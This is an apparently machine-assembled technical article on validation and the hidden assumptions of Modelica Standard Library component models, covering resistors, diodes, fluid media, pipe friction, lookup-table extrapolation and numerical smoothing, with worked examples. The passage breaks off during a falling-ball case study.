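# Validity ranges and hidden assumptions of reusable component models

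## Reusable component models and what it means for one to be valid

A component model is a reusable set of equations for one part of a physical system, such as a resistor, a length of pipe or a block of metal that stores heat. Engineers who simulate a whole machine or building usually pick component models from a library rather than write all the equations themselves. They set each model's parameters, the numbers that distinguish one part from another, such as a resistance or a mass. They then join the models at their connectors, the points where components interact, such as an electrical pin, a mechanical flange or a heat port. A simulation tool collects the equations of all the parts, adds equations for the connections, and solves them together.

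Modelica is a free language for writing such models and has been in development since 1996. The non-profit Modelica Association now maintains it, along with the Modelica Standard Library (MSL), a free collection of commonly used components that works with any conforming simulation tool. According to the association's *Modelica Language Specification* (2026), tools can efficiently handle models with more than a hundred thousand equations, far more than anyone can check by eye.

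### Three parts, eight equations

TwoMasses, a demonstration in the Modelica Standard Library, has three working parts: a hot mass at 100 °C, a cold mass at 0 °C, and a conductor between them (Modelica Association, *Modelica.Thermal.HeatTransfer.Examples*). The code gives each mass a heat capacity $C$ of 15 joules per kelvin and the conductor a conductance $G$ of 10 watts per kelvin (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *Modelica.Thermal.HeatTransfer.Examples*).

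Every port carries two variables, a temperature and a heat flow. The masses have one port each and the conductor has two, so there are eight unknowns. The components supply four equations. Each mass obeys $C\,dT/dt = Q$, where $Q$ is the heat flowing in. The conductor obeys $Q = G(T_a - T_b)$, and a further equation makes heat leave one end as fast as it enters the other. The two connections supply the remaining four: at each joint the tool sets the temperatures equal and makes the heat flows sum to zero. (In an electrical circuit the same rule equates voltages and balances currents.) Most of the eight are trivial, and after substitution two remain:

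$$C\frac{dT_1}{dt} = -G(T_1 - T_2), \qquad C\frac{dT_2}{dt} = G(T_1 - T_2)$$

The temperature difference therefore shrinks as $100\,e^{-2Gt/C}$. After one second the masses are at 63.2 °C and 36.8 °C, and after five seconds both are within 0.1 °C of 50 °C.

The conductor is reusable because its author did not need to know what would be connected to its two ends or which end would be hotter. But the equations describe only parts of a certain kind. *Modelica Association's Modelica.Thermal.HeatTransfer.Components.HeatCapacitor*, the documentation of the model for the masses, states that the model assumes a single temperature throughout the volume and a heat capacity that does not vary with temperature. The circuit as a whole also rests on the unwritten assumption that no heat escapes to the room, because it has no connection to the room.

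### Valid for what?

Suppose the real conductor carries heat only half as well as the model's. The model still gives the correct final temperature, because that equals the total initial energy divided by the total heat capacity and does not depend on $G$. After one second, however, the real hot mass is at 75.7 °C and the simulated one is at 63.2 °C. Whether this 12.5-degree error matters depends on what the engineer will use the temperature for.

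So a claim that a model is valid is incomplete unless it specifies a purpose, a quantity of interest, a tolerance and a set of conditions. The model's validity range is the set of conditions under which its error in that quantity stays within the tolerance.

The standard definition of validation comes from *Terminology for model credibility* (Schlesinger, Crosbie and colleagues, 1979), a two-page vocabulary published by a committee of the Society for Computer Simulation. It defines validation as substantiation that a computerized model, within its domain of applicability, has a "satisfactory range of accuracy consistent with the intended application of the model". Mertens and Denil (2025) point out in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* that this wording ties a validation to a domain, an accuracy and a purpose, so anyone who uses the model outside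 that domain or for a different purpose has to validate it again.

The committee's "domain of applicability" covers only the conditions for which somebody has tested the model, compared it with reality as far as possible and judged it suitable. The "domain of intended application" covers the conditions for which the equations are meant to match reality. A library component's domain of intended application can be much larger than its domain of applicability.

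*Secrets of Successful Simulation Studies* (Law, 2025) instead defines a valid model as one that leads to decisions similar to those people would make if experimenting on the system itself were feasible and affordable. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a plastic clip rated to 80 °C will survive on the cold mass, and the model predicts that the clip will reach 50 °C. The prediction could be off by 25 degrees and the decision would still be right. If the clip were rated to 51 °C, an error of two degrees could make the decision wrong. The 1979 definition has the advantage of requiring something measurable. Law's test is closer to what engineers care about, but they can't apply it directly to a system that does not exist yet, because there is no experiment to compare with.

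Under both definitions, a component model in a library is neither valid nor invalid until someone has an application for it. Its developer can establish where it has been accurate and how accurate it was there, but whether that is accurate enough depends on the user's application. Law (2022), in *How to Build Valid and Credible Simulation Models*, recommends re-examining validity each time a model is considered for a new application, because the purpose may differ and some of the assumptions may no longer hold.

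### Solving the equations, describing the part, fitting the use

People often treat three separate questions as one. The narrowest is whether the computer solves the equations correctly. Checking this is called verification, and it requires no comparison with the physical world. In the two-mass example, a tool passes if it returns 63.2 °C after one second, because that is the exact solution. The Modelica specification leaves the numerical method to the tool and fixes only the equations that the result should satisfy as well as possible. A tool can therefore solve the equations correctly even if they don't describe any real system.

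To check whether the equations describe the real part, someone has to put thermometers on two actual blocks and compare the readings with the simulation. Schlesinger and colleagues call the judgement that the equations are adequate "qualification" and the judgement on the running program "validation", but later writers mostly use "validation" for both.

A model can pass both checks and still be wrong for a particular use. Suppose the model matched measurements on copper blocks, but the next user has a concrete block. OpenModelica's page for *BuildSysPro.BaseClasses.HeatTransfer.Components.ThermalConductor*, part of a building-simulation library, lists typical conductivities of 384 watts per metre-kelvin for copper and 1 for concrete. A thick concrete block can stay hot in the middle long after its surface has cooled, so there is no single temperature for the model to predict, even though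 the solver and the copper measurements are still correct. The 1979 vocabulary has a separate term, "certification", for the user's acceptance of the documentation as adequate evidence that the model will serve a specific application.

Credibility is different from validity. Law calls a model credible when the decision-maker and the project team accept it as correct, and he warns that an impressive 3-D animation can make a model credible even when its assumptions are wrong.

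### What the author knows and what the user needs

Reuse makes it impossible to follow the usual advice to validate a model while building it, with the people who know the system close at hand. Malak and Paredis (2004) explain why in *Foundations of Validating Reusable Behavioral Models in Engineering Design Problems*. Validation requires combining knowledge about the model (where it holds and how accurately) with knowledge about the application (which conditions will occur and how much error is tolerable). A team that builds a model for its own project has both. Once the model goes into a library, the author who knows its limits cannot foresee how it will be used, and the people who know the application did not choose the model's simplifications.

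A model's user may be far removed from its creator. Malak and Paredis describe a government agency that wants to run war games or plan logistics and gets its model of a tank or ship from the contractor that built the actual vehicle or vessel. They also expected repositories to keep models available indefinitely, so that designers would have to judge them without consulting their creators. Modelica practitioners have since described the same problem from experience. In the 2021 conference paper *Continuous Development and Management of Credible Modelica Models*, Gall, Otter and colleagues noted that a manufacturer that receives a model from a supplier often has no access to its source code or history.

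Model authors often document a model's limits, but a documented limit can depend on information the author doesn't have. The documentation for the conductor in BuildSysPro, for example, allows for a conductance determined by measurement and "assumed to be constant over the range of operations". The condition is sensible, but only the user knows the range of operations, and even the user may not know how much the part's conductance varies across it.

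Malak and Paredis accept that systematic documentation is enough in some cases, but object that prose is ambiguous between disciplines and becomes unmanageable as models grow. Prose can also leave unclear how closely an assumption must hold, and few assumptions hold exactly. An analyst who sets a small rate of change to zero knows that the error stays small as long as the real rate does, and has a rough sense of how small the rate must be. A user from another field who reads "assumed zero" and sees that the real value is not quite zero cannot tell whether the difference matters. Malak and Paredis therefore proposed that model authors attach a formal bound on the error over stated conditions.

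Law is more optimistic about documents, and calls the written record of assumptions critical for future reuse. But his own cases suggest that such a record works when experts on the real system review it together. In a study of crude-oil tankers sailing from Alaska, only two analysts and one representative of the oil company attended the first meeting, in November 1997. In January 1998, people who knew the operation read the written assumptions aloud together, line by line, and found that many of the important ones were wrong or missing, including those about the effect of severe weather on the port. Someone who downloads a pipe model gets the written assumptions without such a review.

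### Loud and silent failure

Some failures are obvious because the tool fails to translate the model, finds no consistent starting values, or stops partway through a run. These waste time but seldom mislead anyone. Silent violations are more dangerous because the run finishes without a warning and the output looks normal, even though an assumption has failed.

A unit error in a component model can go unnoticed. The Modelica Association gives the example of a length declared in metres and an equation that sets it to 5 cm. A tool that checks units reports a conflict, but other tools may drop the unit and set the length to 5 metres.

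A hundredfold error may be noticed, but smaller errors are less likely to be. Law fitted five probability distributions to the same 200 service times from a single-machine queue and ran 100 simulations with each. The Weibull distribution, which fitted the data best, gave an average wait of 4.36 minutes, and the normal distribution gave 6.04. That is an error of 39 percent, measured against the best-fitting simulation rather than waits in a real queue. The error would be hard to notice because six minutes is a plausible wait and the program with the normal distribution had no bug.

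Physical component models are prone to this because an author who leaves an effect out of the equations usually also leaves out the variable that would reveal it. The two-mass circuit contains no room temperature, so no error can appear in the calculation when heat loss to the room becomes significant. If the blocks sit uninsulated in a room at 20 °C, they will eventually cool to 20 °C, but the simulation settles at 50 °C, a plausible temperature for metal that started at 100 °C.

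A common safeguard is to ask experts whether the results seem reasonable, which Law calls face validity. This check is worth doing because it catches absurd results, but it is weakest against wrong results that look plausible. The user of a borrowed component will have difficulty catching these errors another way because, as Malak and Paredis observe, users generally cannot tell when a model's error is larger than its author reported.

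A component's author can sometimes choose how it fails for a user. Many components take their behaviour from a table of measurements, and a simulation may need a value beyond the last measured point. Gall and colleagues recommend the table setting that turns extrapolation into an error, which stops the run at the edge of the data. If the author allows extrapolation, the run continues with a value that nobody measured.

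## What the components of the Modelica Standard Library assume

Components in the Modelica Standard Library (MSL) simplify physical behavior in several ways. They omit some effects, use one value for a quantity that varies in space, rely on curves fitted to measurements, treat switching as instantaneous, and alter equations to make them easier to solve. A user who knows which kind of simplification a component makes can often guess where it will fail. An omitted effect matters once it grows large, and a fitted curve becomes unreliable outside the range of its data. An equation altered for the solver distorts results wherever the original was hard to solve. Only some of these limits appear in the code as assertions, which are conditions the tool checks during a simulation.

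### Effects left out of the equations

The MSL resistor obeys Ohm's law, with a resistance that changes in a straight line with temperature:

$$v = R_{\text{actual}}\,i, \qquad R_{\text{actual}} = R\,\bigl(1 + \alpha\,(T - T_{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the resistance at the reference temperature $T_{\text{ref}}$, and $\alpha$ is the temperature coefficient. OpenModelica's *Resistor* gives default values of 300.15 K (27 °C) for $T_{\text{ref}}$ and zero for $\alpha$, so the resistance stays constant until the user enters a coefficient.

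The source code of version 3.2, which appears in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Modelica Electrical Analog Basic*, contains one check, which reports "Temperature outside scope of model!" if the factor in brackets falls below a tiny positive number. Casella, in *Inconsistent behaviour of asserts when using the NF*, quotes a compiled version in which that number is $10^{-15}$.

The check only keeps the resistance from reaching zero or changing sign, although its message suggests that the model's accurate temperature range was known. For copper, with a coefficient of about 0.0039 per kelvin, the resistance would reach zero at 44 K, or −229 °C. The Modelica Association's documentation of an older heating resistor gives coefficients of 1 to 7,000 parts per million per kelvin for catalogue parts, and even at the top of that range the resistance stays positive down to −116 °C. The check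 sets no upper temperature limit for a part with a positive coefficient. At copper's melting point of 1,085 °C, the formula gives 5.1 times the reference resistance, and the result keeps rising linearly above that temperature.

With the default settings the check cannot fail, because the resistor's optional heat port is off. In *Modelica.Electrical.Analog.Interfaces.TwoPin*, a part without a heat port keeps a fixed temperature, and the resistor's code sets that temperature to $T_{\text{ref}}$. The factor is then exactly 1 whatever the coefficient. A user who enters the coefficient for copper but forgets the heat port gets a constant resistance and no message. The simulation also leaves out self-heating. A 10-ohm resistor across 12 volts dissipates 14.4 watts, enough to burn out an ordinary quarter-watt part, but the simulated one stays at 27 °C.

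The documentation can be wrong even for a part this simple. OpenModelica's page lists the resistor's fixed temperature as 293.15 K, which is the default of the general model from which the resistor inherits its heat port. The resistor overrides that default. *Ideal linear electrical resistor*, another copy of the documentation, shows the correct value. The 7-degree difference would change the resistance of copper by 2.7 percent.

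Both pages also allow $R$ to be positive, zero or negative. Designers of electronic circuits sometimes want a negative resistance, but a mistyped minus sign turns the 10-ohm resistor into a 14.4-watt source. The assertion doesn't catch this error because it tests the temperature factor, not $R$. For the variable resistor, whose resistance is an input signal, the documentation recommends that the signal not cross zero, because the circuit equations may then have no unique solution.

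Another MSL component uses the same factor without an assertion to keep it from going negative. OpenModelica's *Modelica.Thermal.HeatTransfer.Sources.FixedHeatFlow* (2026) describes a heat source whose output can vary as $1 + \alpha(T - T_{\text{ref}})$. If $\alpha$ is −0.01 per kelvin, the output falls to zero at 100 K above the reference temperature. Above that temperature, the source absorbs heat.

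The library documents some omissions well. The page for the constant voltage source, *Modelica.Electrical.Analog.Sources.ConstantVoltage*, warns that the model has no internal resistance and that a battery modelled this way "will never be unloaded". A short circuit of one milliohm across a 12-volt source therefore draws 12,000 amperes for as long as the simulation lasts. The ideal inductor obeys $v = L\,di/dt$, so a constant 12 volts across 10 millihenries raises the current by 1,200 amperes every second, without the saturation that would set in if the coil had an iron core. Users who need to model saturation can use the saturating inductor, which the Modelica Association's *Modelica Electrical Analog Basic* (documentation for version 4.1.0) lists next to the ideal one.

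The ideal gear works in the same spirit. Its equations fix the ratio of the two shaft angles and the ratio of the two torques:

$$\varphi_a = r\,\varphi_b, \qquad \tau_b = -r\,\tau_a$$

The documentation for the library's ideal gear states that it has no inertia, elasticity, damping or backlash (the play between the teeth). The model also has no torque limit, so it cannot represent broken teeth. Whether the missing backlash matters depends on the use. Half a degree of play moves the tip of a one-metre robot arm by almost 9 millimetres, which would be serious for a welding robot but irrelevant to an estimate of its energy consumption.

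Fluid models can fail in more ways because a fluid can change phase. SimpleLiquidWater is a medium, a set of property equations that pipes and vessels share. It gives water a constant density of 995.586 kg/m³, a constant heat capacity of 4,184 J/(kg·K) and a constant viscosity of 0.001 Pa·s. An assertion requires the temperature to stay between 272.15 and 403.15 K (−1 and 130 °C).

This check does not include pressure, although water at 130 °C remains liquid only above about 2.7 bar. If a kilogram of water in an open vessel at 100 °C receives 84 kilojoules of heat, the simulated water reaches 120 °C, which is within the permitted range, whereas real water stays at 100 °C and about 37 grams of it boil away.

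The constants are also less accurate at high temperatures. At 100 °C the model's density is 4 percent too high, which many users can accept, but its viscosity is about 3.5 times the real value. The constant density also excludes thermal expansion. Real water expands by almost 3 percent between 20 and 80 °C, so a sealed heating circuit without an expansion vessel can burst, but a simulation with SimpleLiquidWater does not show this risk.

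### One number for a whole region

Engineers commonly judge the heat capacitor's assumption of a single temperature by the Biot number:

$$\mathrm{Bi} = \frac{h\,L}{k}$$

The Biot number is $hL/k$, where $h$ measures how readily heat crosses the surface, $L$ is half the thickness of the block and $k$ is the conductivity of the material. A Biot number below about 0.1 means that heat spreads through the block much faster than it leaves, so a single temperature describes the block well. For a block 20 cm thick in still air, $h$ is around 10 watts per square metre-kelvin. With the conductivities from BuildSysPro, the Biot number is then about 0.003 for copper and 1 for concrete.

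Adding this check to the heat capacitor would require changing its interface, because the component's only physical parameter is its total heat capacity. It has no parameters for thickness, conductivity or surface area, so it models a copper block and a concrete block identically if they have the same total heat capacity.

The thermal conductor makes the opposite simplification. Wolfram's *Resistor*, the documentation of an MSL example circuit, calls it a "lumped thermal element transporting heat without storing it". In the model, if one side of the conductor warms, more heat leaves the other side at once. In a real wall, heat needs roughly a day to spread through 20 cm of concrete, judging by the square of the thickness divided by the thermal diffusivity. The conductor therefore suits calculations of a wall's average heat loss over a winter, but it gives the wrong timing for a hot afternoon.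 To get the timing right, a user can divide the wall into layers thin enough for one temperature to describe each, and model them as a chain of capacitors and conductors.

### Curves fitted to measurements

The MSL's ideal gases combine a law of physics with a curve fit. The density follows from $\rho = p/(R_s T)$, where $R_s$ is the gas constant for the particular gas. The heat capacity comes from a polynomial with coefficients published by NASA:

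$$\frac{c_p}{R_s} = a_1 T^{-2} + a_2 T^{-1} + a_3 + a_4 T + a_5 T^2 + a_6 T^3 + a_7 T^4$$

One set of coefficients applies below 1,000 K and another above. An assertion limits the temperature to the range of the fit, 200 to 6,000 K.

The ideal gas law neglects the attraction between molecules and the space they occupy, so it fails at high pressure and near condensation. The assertion does not check for this. At 300 K and 100 bar, the law gives carbon dioxide a density of 176 kg/m³, but real carbon dioxide is a liquid under those conditions, with a density of about 800 kg/m³. The run continues because the temperature is well within the permitted range. The model also leaves out chemical reactions. Its fitted curve is accurate for carbon dioxide, but much of the gas would split into carbon monoxide and oxygen well below the 6,000 K upper limit.

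The library offers a much more accurate medium for water and steam, based on IF97, an international standard for industrial calculations. The standard divides the range of pressure and temperature into five regions and gives a fitted formula for each. In most regions the formula gives the Gibbs energy $g(p,T)$, and the other properties follow from its derivatives. For example, the density $\rho$ comes from $1/\rho = \partial g/\partial p$ at constant temperature. The formulas cover 0 to 800 °C at pressures up to 100 megapascals, and up to 2,000 °C at lower pressures.

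IF97 handles boiling, so the open vessel from the earlier example would behave correctly. But its formulas describe only pure water in equilibrium. They don't account for seawater's slightly higher boiling point, or for very clean water briefly heating past its boiling point before bubbles form.

The code rejects some inputs, such as pressures below the triple point, the 612 pascals at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist. But a particular tool may not run these checks. Ruge, in *missing assert*, reported that OpenModelica accepted a request for the boiling temperature at −1 pascal. A developer replied that the tool had never executed the equation.

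R134a, a refrigerant common in car air conditioners, has a similarly detailed fitted equation. Its documentation restricts use to pressures between 0.0039 and 700 bar and temperatures between 169.85 and 455 K. Within this range, pressure and temperature don't determine the density at the boundary between liquid and vapour. At 20 °C and 5.7 bar, for example, the two can coexist in any proportion, so the density can be anything from 28 kg/m³ for pure vapour to 1,225 kg/m³ for pure liquid. The library therefore uses pressure and enthalpy (a measure of heat content) as its main variables. The function that accepts pressure and temperature instead cannot represent a mixture of liquid and vapour. A guard function takes effect when the temperature is within 1 K of the boundary or the pressure is within 1,000 pascals of the critical pressure, above which the boundary disappears.

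This guard fits the physics better than the resistor's check, because it acts close to the states where the function breaks down. But a cooling circuit normally operates across the phase boundary, so anyone who specifies its state by pressure and temperature will trigger the guard.

Pipe friction also rests on fitted curves. The MSL's detailed pipe model uses

$$\Delta p = \lambda\,\frac{L}{D}\,\frac{\rho\,v^2}{2}$$

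where $L$ and $D$ are the pipe's length and diameter, and the average velocity $v$ stands for a flow that is fast in the middle and stationary at the wall. The friction factor $\lambda$ depends on the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Below about 2,000 the flow is smooth, or laminar, and theory gives $\lambda = 64/\mathrm{Re}$. Above 4,000 the flow is turbulent, and the model uses a formula fitted to experiments.

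In the transition region between laminar and turbulent flow, real flow may switch back and forth between the two. At a Reynolds number of 3,000, the laminar formula gives a friction factor of 0.021, and a standard formula for turbulent flow in smooth pipes gives 0.043. The MSL joins the two regimes with a smooth curve, so the simulation shows one steady pressure loss where the real loss could be half or double that of a neighbouring pipe. The documentation describes this transition, but the simulation gives no warning when the flow enters it. The formulas also assume steady flow in a long, straight pipe, so a bend or valve needs its own component.

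### Lookup tables and what happens past their ends

When no formula is available, an engineer can enter measured points in a table, and the model interpolates between them. The Modelica Association's *Modelica.Blocks.Tables* documents table blocks with one or two input dimensions in version 4.1.0 of the library. OpenModelica's *Enumeration defining the extrapolation of table interpolation* lists four settings for an input beyond the last point: hold the end value, continue with the slope at the end, repeat the table periodically, or stop with an error.

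When an input falls outside the table, the one-dimensional block continues with the slope at the table's end by default, according to OpenModelica's *CombiTable1Ds* page. A separate switch, off by default, controls warnings about such inputs.

Suppose an engineer measures the efficiency of a gearbox at two torques and finds 0.86 at 40 newton-metres and 0.94 at 80. The table has two rows, and between them the block draws a straight line that rises by 0.002 per newton-metre. During the simulation the torque reaches 130 newton-metres. The default setting gives

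$$0.94 + 0.002 \times (130 - 80) = 1.04$$

The gearbox now has an efficiency of 104 percent, so if 10 kilowatts go in, 10.4 come out. If another component calculates the waste heat as input minus output, it gets −400 watts and the gearbox cools down. The simulation finishes without a message, and an engineer who looks only at the vehicle's speed would see a small, plausible improvement.

| Setting | Efficiency at 130 newton-metres | What the user sees by default |
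|---|---|---|
| LastTwoPoints (default) | 1.04 | Nothing |
| HoldLastPoint | 0.94 | Nothing |
| Periodic | 0.88 | Nothing |
| NoExtrapolation | None | An error that stops the run |

Holding the last value prevents the impossible result, but 0.94 is also a guess, because nobody has measured the efficiency at 130 newton-metres. It may be harder to notice because it looks reasonable. The periodic setting repeats the table, so 130 newton-metres gives the same efficiency as 50. Repeating the table makes sense for a daily temperature profile or a crankshaft angle, but not for torque.

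Altair's *CombiTable1Ds* reproduces the block's source code from a somewhat older release. Two assertions compare the input with the ends of the table, but the code includes them only if the user has switched the warnings on. Even then, they print a warning and let the run continue. They apply only to LastTwoPoints and HoldLastPoint, so a table with periodic extrapolation never triggers a warning.

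The MSL documentation gives an example of a table of squares with the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 16). For an input of −1, the stated output is −1, which is impossible because no real number has a negative square. The documentation presents this as an illustration of extrapolation, which is fair, since the block contains no information that the numbers are squares.

The size of the error depends on where the last two points lie. In another Modelica Association example, a table of squares that takes time as its input ends with the points (3, 9) and (4, 16), and its output at time 5 is 23 instead of 25. The first table has no point between 2 and 4, so its last slope is 6 rather than 7 and it would give 22.

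Errors also occur between the points in the table. At 1.5 the table of squares returns 2.5 instead of 2.25, because a straight line between two points on this curve lies above the curve. A user can choose a smooth curve instead, but some smooth curves overshoot. The documentation recommends no single method, but it notes that two of them (Fritsch-Butland and Steffen) preserve monotonicity, so an output that rises from one point to the next never exceeds the higher value between them. A table with only one row returns its single value for every input.

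Secondary descriptions of the tables are often out of date. OpenModelica's *CombiTable2DExtra* documents another library's workaround for the standard two-dimensional table, which it describes as not allowing extrapolation to be disabled. MSL 4.1.0 has an extrapolation setting for that table. Tools have also departed from the library's documentation. Frenkel, in *Implementation of Modelica.Blocks.Tables.CombiTable2D Interpolation outside interval is wrong*, reported that OpenModelica held the end value where the MSL documentation specified a straight-line continuation. Developers fixed this long ago, but until then two tools could give different results for the same model and data.

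Libraries that build on the MSL can pass the problem on. TransiEnt, a library for simulating energy networks, wraps the one-dimensional table in its own component. The component's documentation page, OpenModelica's *TransiEnt.Basics.Tables.GenericCombiTable1Ds* (2025), has a heading for limits of validity, but the only text under it is a template placeholder, "Description" in brackets. Still, only the engineer who enters the measurements knows where they end, so that engineer has to decide whether to use NoExtrapolation, the setting Gall and colleagues recommend.

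### Switches that act instantly

A diode lets current through in one direction and blocks it in the other. The MSL's ideal diode models this with two straight lines, behaving like a very small resistance when conducting and a very large one when blocking. OpenModelica's *IdealDiode* lists default values of $10^{-5}$ ohms for the conducting resistance, $10^{-5}$ siemens (100,000 ohms) for the blocking conductance, and zero for the threshold voltage.

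The ideal diode switches instantly between the two lines of its current-voltage characteristic. This suits an engineer who wants to know the average output of a power converter that switches thousands of times per second. A real diode briefly conducts backwards after the voltage reverses, which can cause much of the power loss in a converter that switches very often. The ideal diode leaves out this loss at any switching frequency.

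The ideal diode also underestimates the heat produced while conducting. At 10 amperes it drops 0.1 millivolts and dissipates one milliwatt, so an engineer relying on it would leave out the heat sink. At the same current, the more detailed MSL diode, with its default values, drops 0.68 volts and dissipates 6.8 watts.

At 400 volts in reverse, the ideal diode leaks 4 milliamperes and dissipates 1.6 watts, while the detailed one leaks about 5 microamperes. The ideal diode therefore produces hundreds of times more heat than the detailed one when blocking, although it produces thousands of times less when conducting.

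The leak helps keep the circuit equations solvable and has little to do with any particular diode. If the resistance in the conducting state were exactly zero, two conducting diodes in parallel could share a current in infinitely many ways, so the equations would have no unique solution. Part of a circuit could also be cut off from everything else, and have no defined voltage, if the conductance in the blocking state were exactly zero. Small non-zero values avoid both problems.

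### Changes made for the solver

The more detailed diode follows the exponential law from semiconductor physics, with a large resistance in parallel:

$$i = I_{ds}\left(e^{v/V_t} - 1\right) + \frac{v}{R}$$

The Modelica Association gives the diode's saturation current $I_{ds}$ a default of one microampere, and Wolfram lists 0.04 volts for $V_t$ and $10^8$ ohms for $R$. With these values, the exponential in the diode equation overflows ordinary double-precision arithmetic at 28.4 volts, when the exponent reaches about 710. No working diode would have that forward voltage across it, but a solver works by improving on a guess, and in a 48-volt circuit an early guess could easily put the full 48 volts across the diode.

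The library's authors therefore replaced the top of the curve. When the exponent exceeds a parameter called Maxexp, which is 15 by default, the model continues along a straight line "to avoid overflow", as OpenModelica's documentation explains. The helper function in Wolfram's *exlin* performs the replacement:

$$e^{x} \;\rightarrow\; e^{15}\,(1 + x - 15) \qquad \text{for } x > 15$$

The line starts at 0.6 volts, where the current is 3.3 amperes, and matches the exponential's value and slope there. At higher voltages, the exponential quickly rises above the line.

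| Voltage | Exponential law | MSL diode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 V | 3.3 A | 3.3 A |
| 0.8 V | 485 A | 20 A |
| 1.0 V | 72,000 A | 36 A |

The MSL's numbers are more believable. In a real diode, the resistance of the silicon and the leads limits the current at high voltage, so the measured curve also bends towards a straight line. But the slope of the MSL's line depends on the choice of 15 for Maxexp. It corresponds to a resistance of 12 milliohms, and a user who raised Maxexp to 17 to improve the accuracy would reduce that to less than 2 milliohms, even though the part was the same. A diode rectifier that carries 50 amperes in normal use operates on this line much of the time, so its simulated losses depend on a value that an author chose for numerical reasons.

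The simple diode model omits reverse breakdown. Real diodes break down at some reverse voltage, often between 50 and 1,000 volts, and then conduct heavily. At 1,000 volts in reverse, the model leaks only 11 microamperes.

Some descriptions of the diode are also outdated. An older Modelica Association documentation page states that the diode's electrical behaviour does not yet depend on temperature, but OpenModelica's newer page describes an option that adds this dependence.

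Fluid components can also cause numerical problems near zero flow. In turbulent flow, the pressure loss $\Delta p$ in a valve or fitting grows with the square of the mass flow $\dot m$, so $\dot m = C\sqrt{\Delta p}$. The slope of this function is infinite at $\Delta p = 0$. A solver that uses slopes to improve its guesses can fail there, and the system reaches that point whenever a pump stops or a flow reverses.

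The MSL's fluid library contains a function called regRoot for this purpose. It replaces the square root with

$$\sqrt{\Delta p} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta p}{\left(\Delta p^2 + \delta^2\right)^{1/4}}$$

where $\delta$ is a small pressure. When the pressure difference is much larger than $\delta$, the result is nearly the square root. When it is much smaller, the result is nearly a straight line through zero with the finite slope $1/\sqrt{\delta}$.

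For a valve that passes 1 kg/s at a pressure difference of 10,000 pascals, with $\delta$ set to 100 pascals, the smoothed formula gives a flow 0.0025 percent below the square-root formula at full flow. At 100 pascals it is 16 percent below. At 1 pascal the square-root formula gives 10 grams per second and the smoothed formula gives 1 gram per second. A comparison with measurements at normal flow would confirm the model to four digits but would not test its behaviour when the pump is off.

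The difference can matter for safety. When a pump fails, some cooling circuits continue to circulate because warm water is lighter than cold water. A column of water one metre high at 60 °C, next to one at 40 °C, produces a driving pressure of about 88 pascals. In the example valve, the smoothed formula would understate the resulting flow by 19 percent. (With SimpleLiquidWater there would be no flow at all, because its density does not change with temperature.)

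Smoothing also changes how a process ends. When two vessels are connected by an opening that follows the square-root law, their pressures become equal in a finite time and the flow stops. With the smoothed law, the pressure difference shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. Real flow behaves more like the smoothed version, because at low speed it becomes laminar and the pressure loss becomes proportional to the flow. But the ratio of pressure loss to flow then depends on the fluid's viscosity and the shape of the opening, whereas in the smoothed formula it depends on $\delta$.

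Knowing the physics helps less with these alterations than with the others. An engineer who knows gears will think of backlash, and one who knows refrigerants will be careful near the boiling point. But nobody would infer from the physics of diodes that the current law changes at 0.6 volts, or from the physics of valves that a parameter called $\delta$ governs a leak. A user has to find these limits in the code or its documentation, then compare them with the voltages and flows in the application.

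### Ten components compared

The media and mechanical entries refer to the 4.x releases of the library. "Documented" means the limit or idealization appears in the component's documentation.

| Component | Governing equation | Main assumption and its origin | Numerical limit | Checked or documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | $v = R(1+\alpha(T-T_{\text{ref}}))\,i$ | Straight-line temperature law; self-heating omitted by default | Temperature factor above about $10^{-15}$ | Factor checked; accuracy of the straight line neither |
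| Diode | $i = I_{ds}(e^{v/V_t}-1)+v/R$ | Straight line at high voltage, for the solver; breakdown omitted | Line begins at exponent 15 (0.6 V by default) | Line documented, no warning; missing breakdown not checked |
| Ideal diode | Two straight lines | Ideal switching | None | Documented as ideal, not checked |
| SimpleLiquidWater | $\rho$, $c_p$ and viscosity constant | Boiling and expansion omitted | 272.15 to 403.15 K | Temperature checked; boiling not checked |
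| Water and steam, IF97 | $1/\rho = \partial g/\partial p$ | Fitted formulas for pure water in equilibrium | 0 to 800 °C up to 100 MPa; up to 2,000 °C at lower pressure | Range documented, partly checked |
| Ideal gas | $\rho = p/(R_sT)$, with fitted $c_p(T)$ | Molecular attraction and size omitted; fitted heat capacity | 200 to 6,000 K; no pressure limit | Temperature checked; high pressure not checked |
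| R134a | Fitted equation of state | Pressure and temperature cannot describe a mixture | 0.0039 to 700 bar, 169.85 to 455 K; 1 K from the phase boundary for the pressure-temperature function | Range documented; a guard acts near the boundary |
| Pipe friction | $\Delta p = \lambda(L/D)\rho v^2/2$ | One average velocity; fitted friction factor | Uncertain between Reynolds numbers of about 2,000 and 4,000 | Transition documented, no warning |
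| Ideal gear | $\varphi_a = r\varphi_b$, $\tau_b = -r\tau_a$ | Inertia, elasticity, damping and backlash omitted | None | Documented, not checked |
| Lookup table | Curve through measured points | Fitted data, extended past both ends | First and last points of the table | Documented; warning off by default |

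## Why lists of assumptions stay incomplete

The limits in the previous section came from documentation, source code and some knowledge of physics, and such a search may not find everything. In *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005) tested how much people miss, using a model of a ball falling through a fluid. This model is simpler than many library components.

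### Twenty-nine constraints on a falling ball

The model describes a perfectly smooth sphere of diameter $d$ and mass $m$ that falls straight down through a fluid of constant density $\rho_f$ and constant kinematic viscosity $\nu$ (viscosity divided by density). It gives the sphere's height and velocity until the sphere hits the ground, where it stays. With upward velocity as positive, and $m_f = \pi d^3 \rho_f/6$ as the mass of the displaced fluid, Newton's second law gives

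$$m\frac{dv}{dt} = -mg + m_f\,g - \tfrac{1}{2}m_f\frac{dv}{dt} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho_f\,\frac{\pi d^2}{4}\,c_d\,v\,|v|$$

The terms on the right are the weight, the buoyancy, the resistance of the surrounding fluid to being accelerated, and the drag. The drag coefficient $c_d$ depends on the Reynolds number, $vd/\nu$, through a curve fitted to experiments. It stays at 0.5 for Reynolds numbers between 400 and 300,000, then drops to about 0.08 as the flow near the surface turns turbulent.

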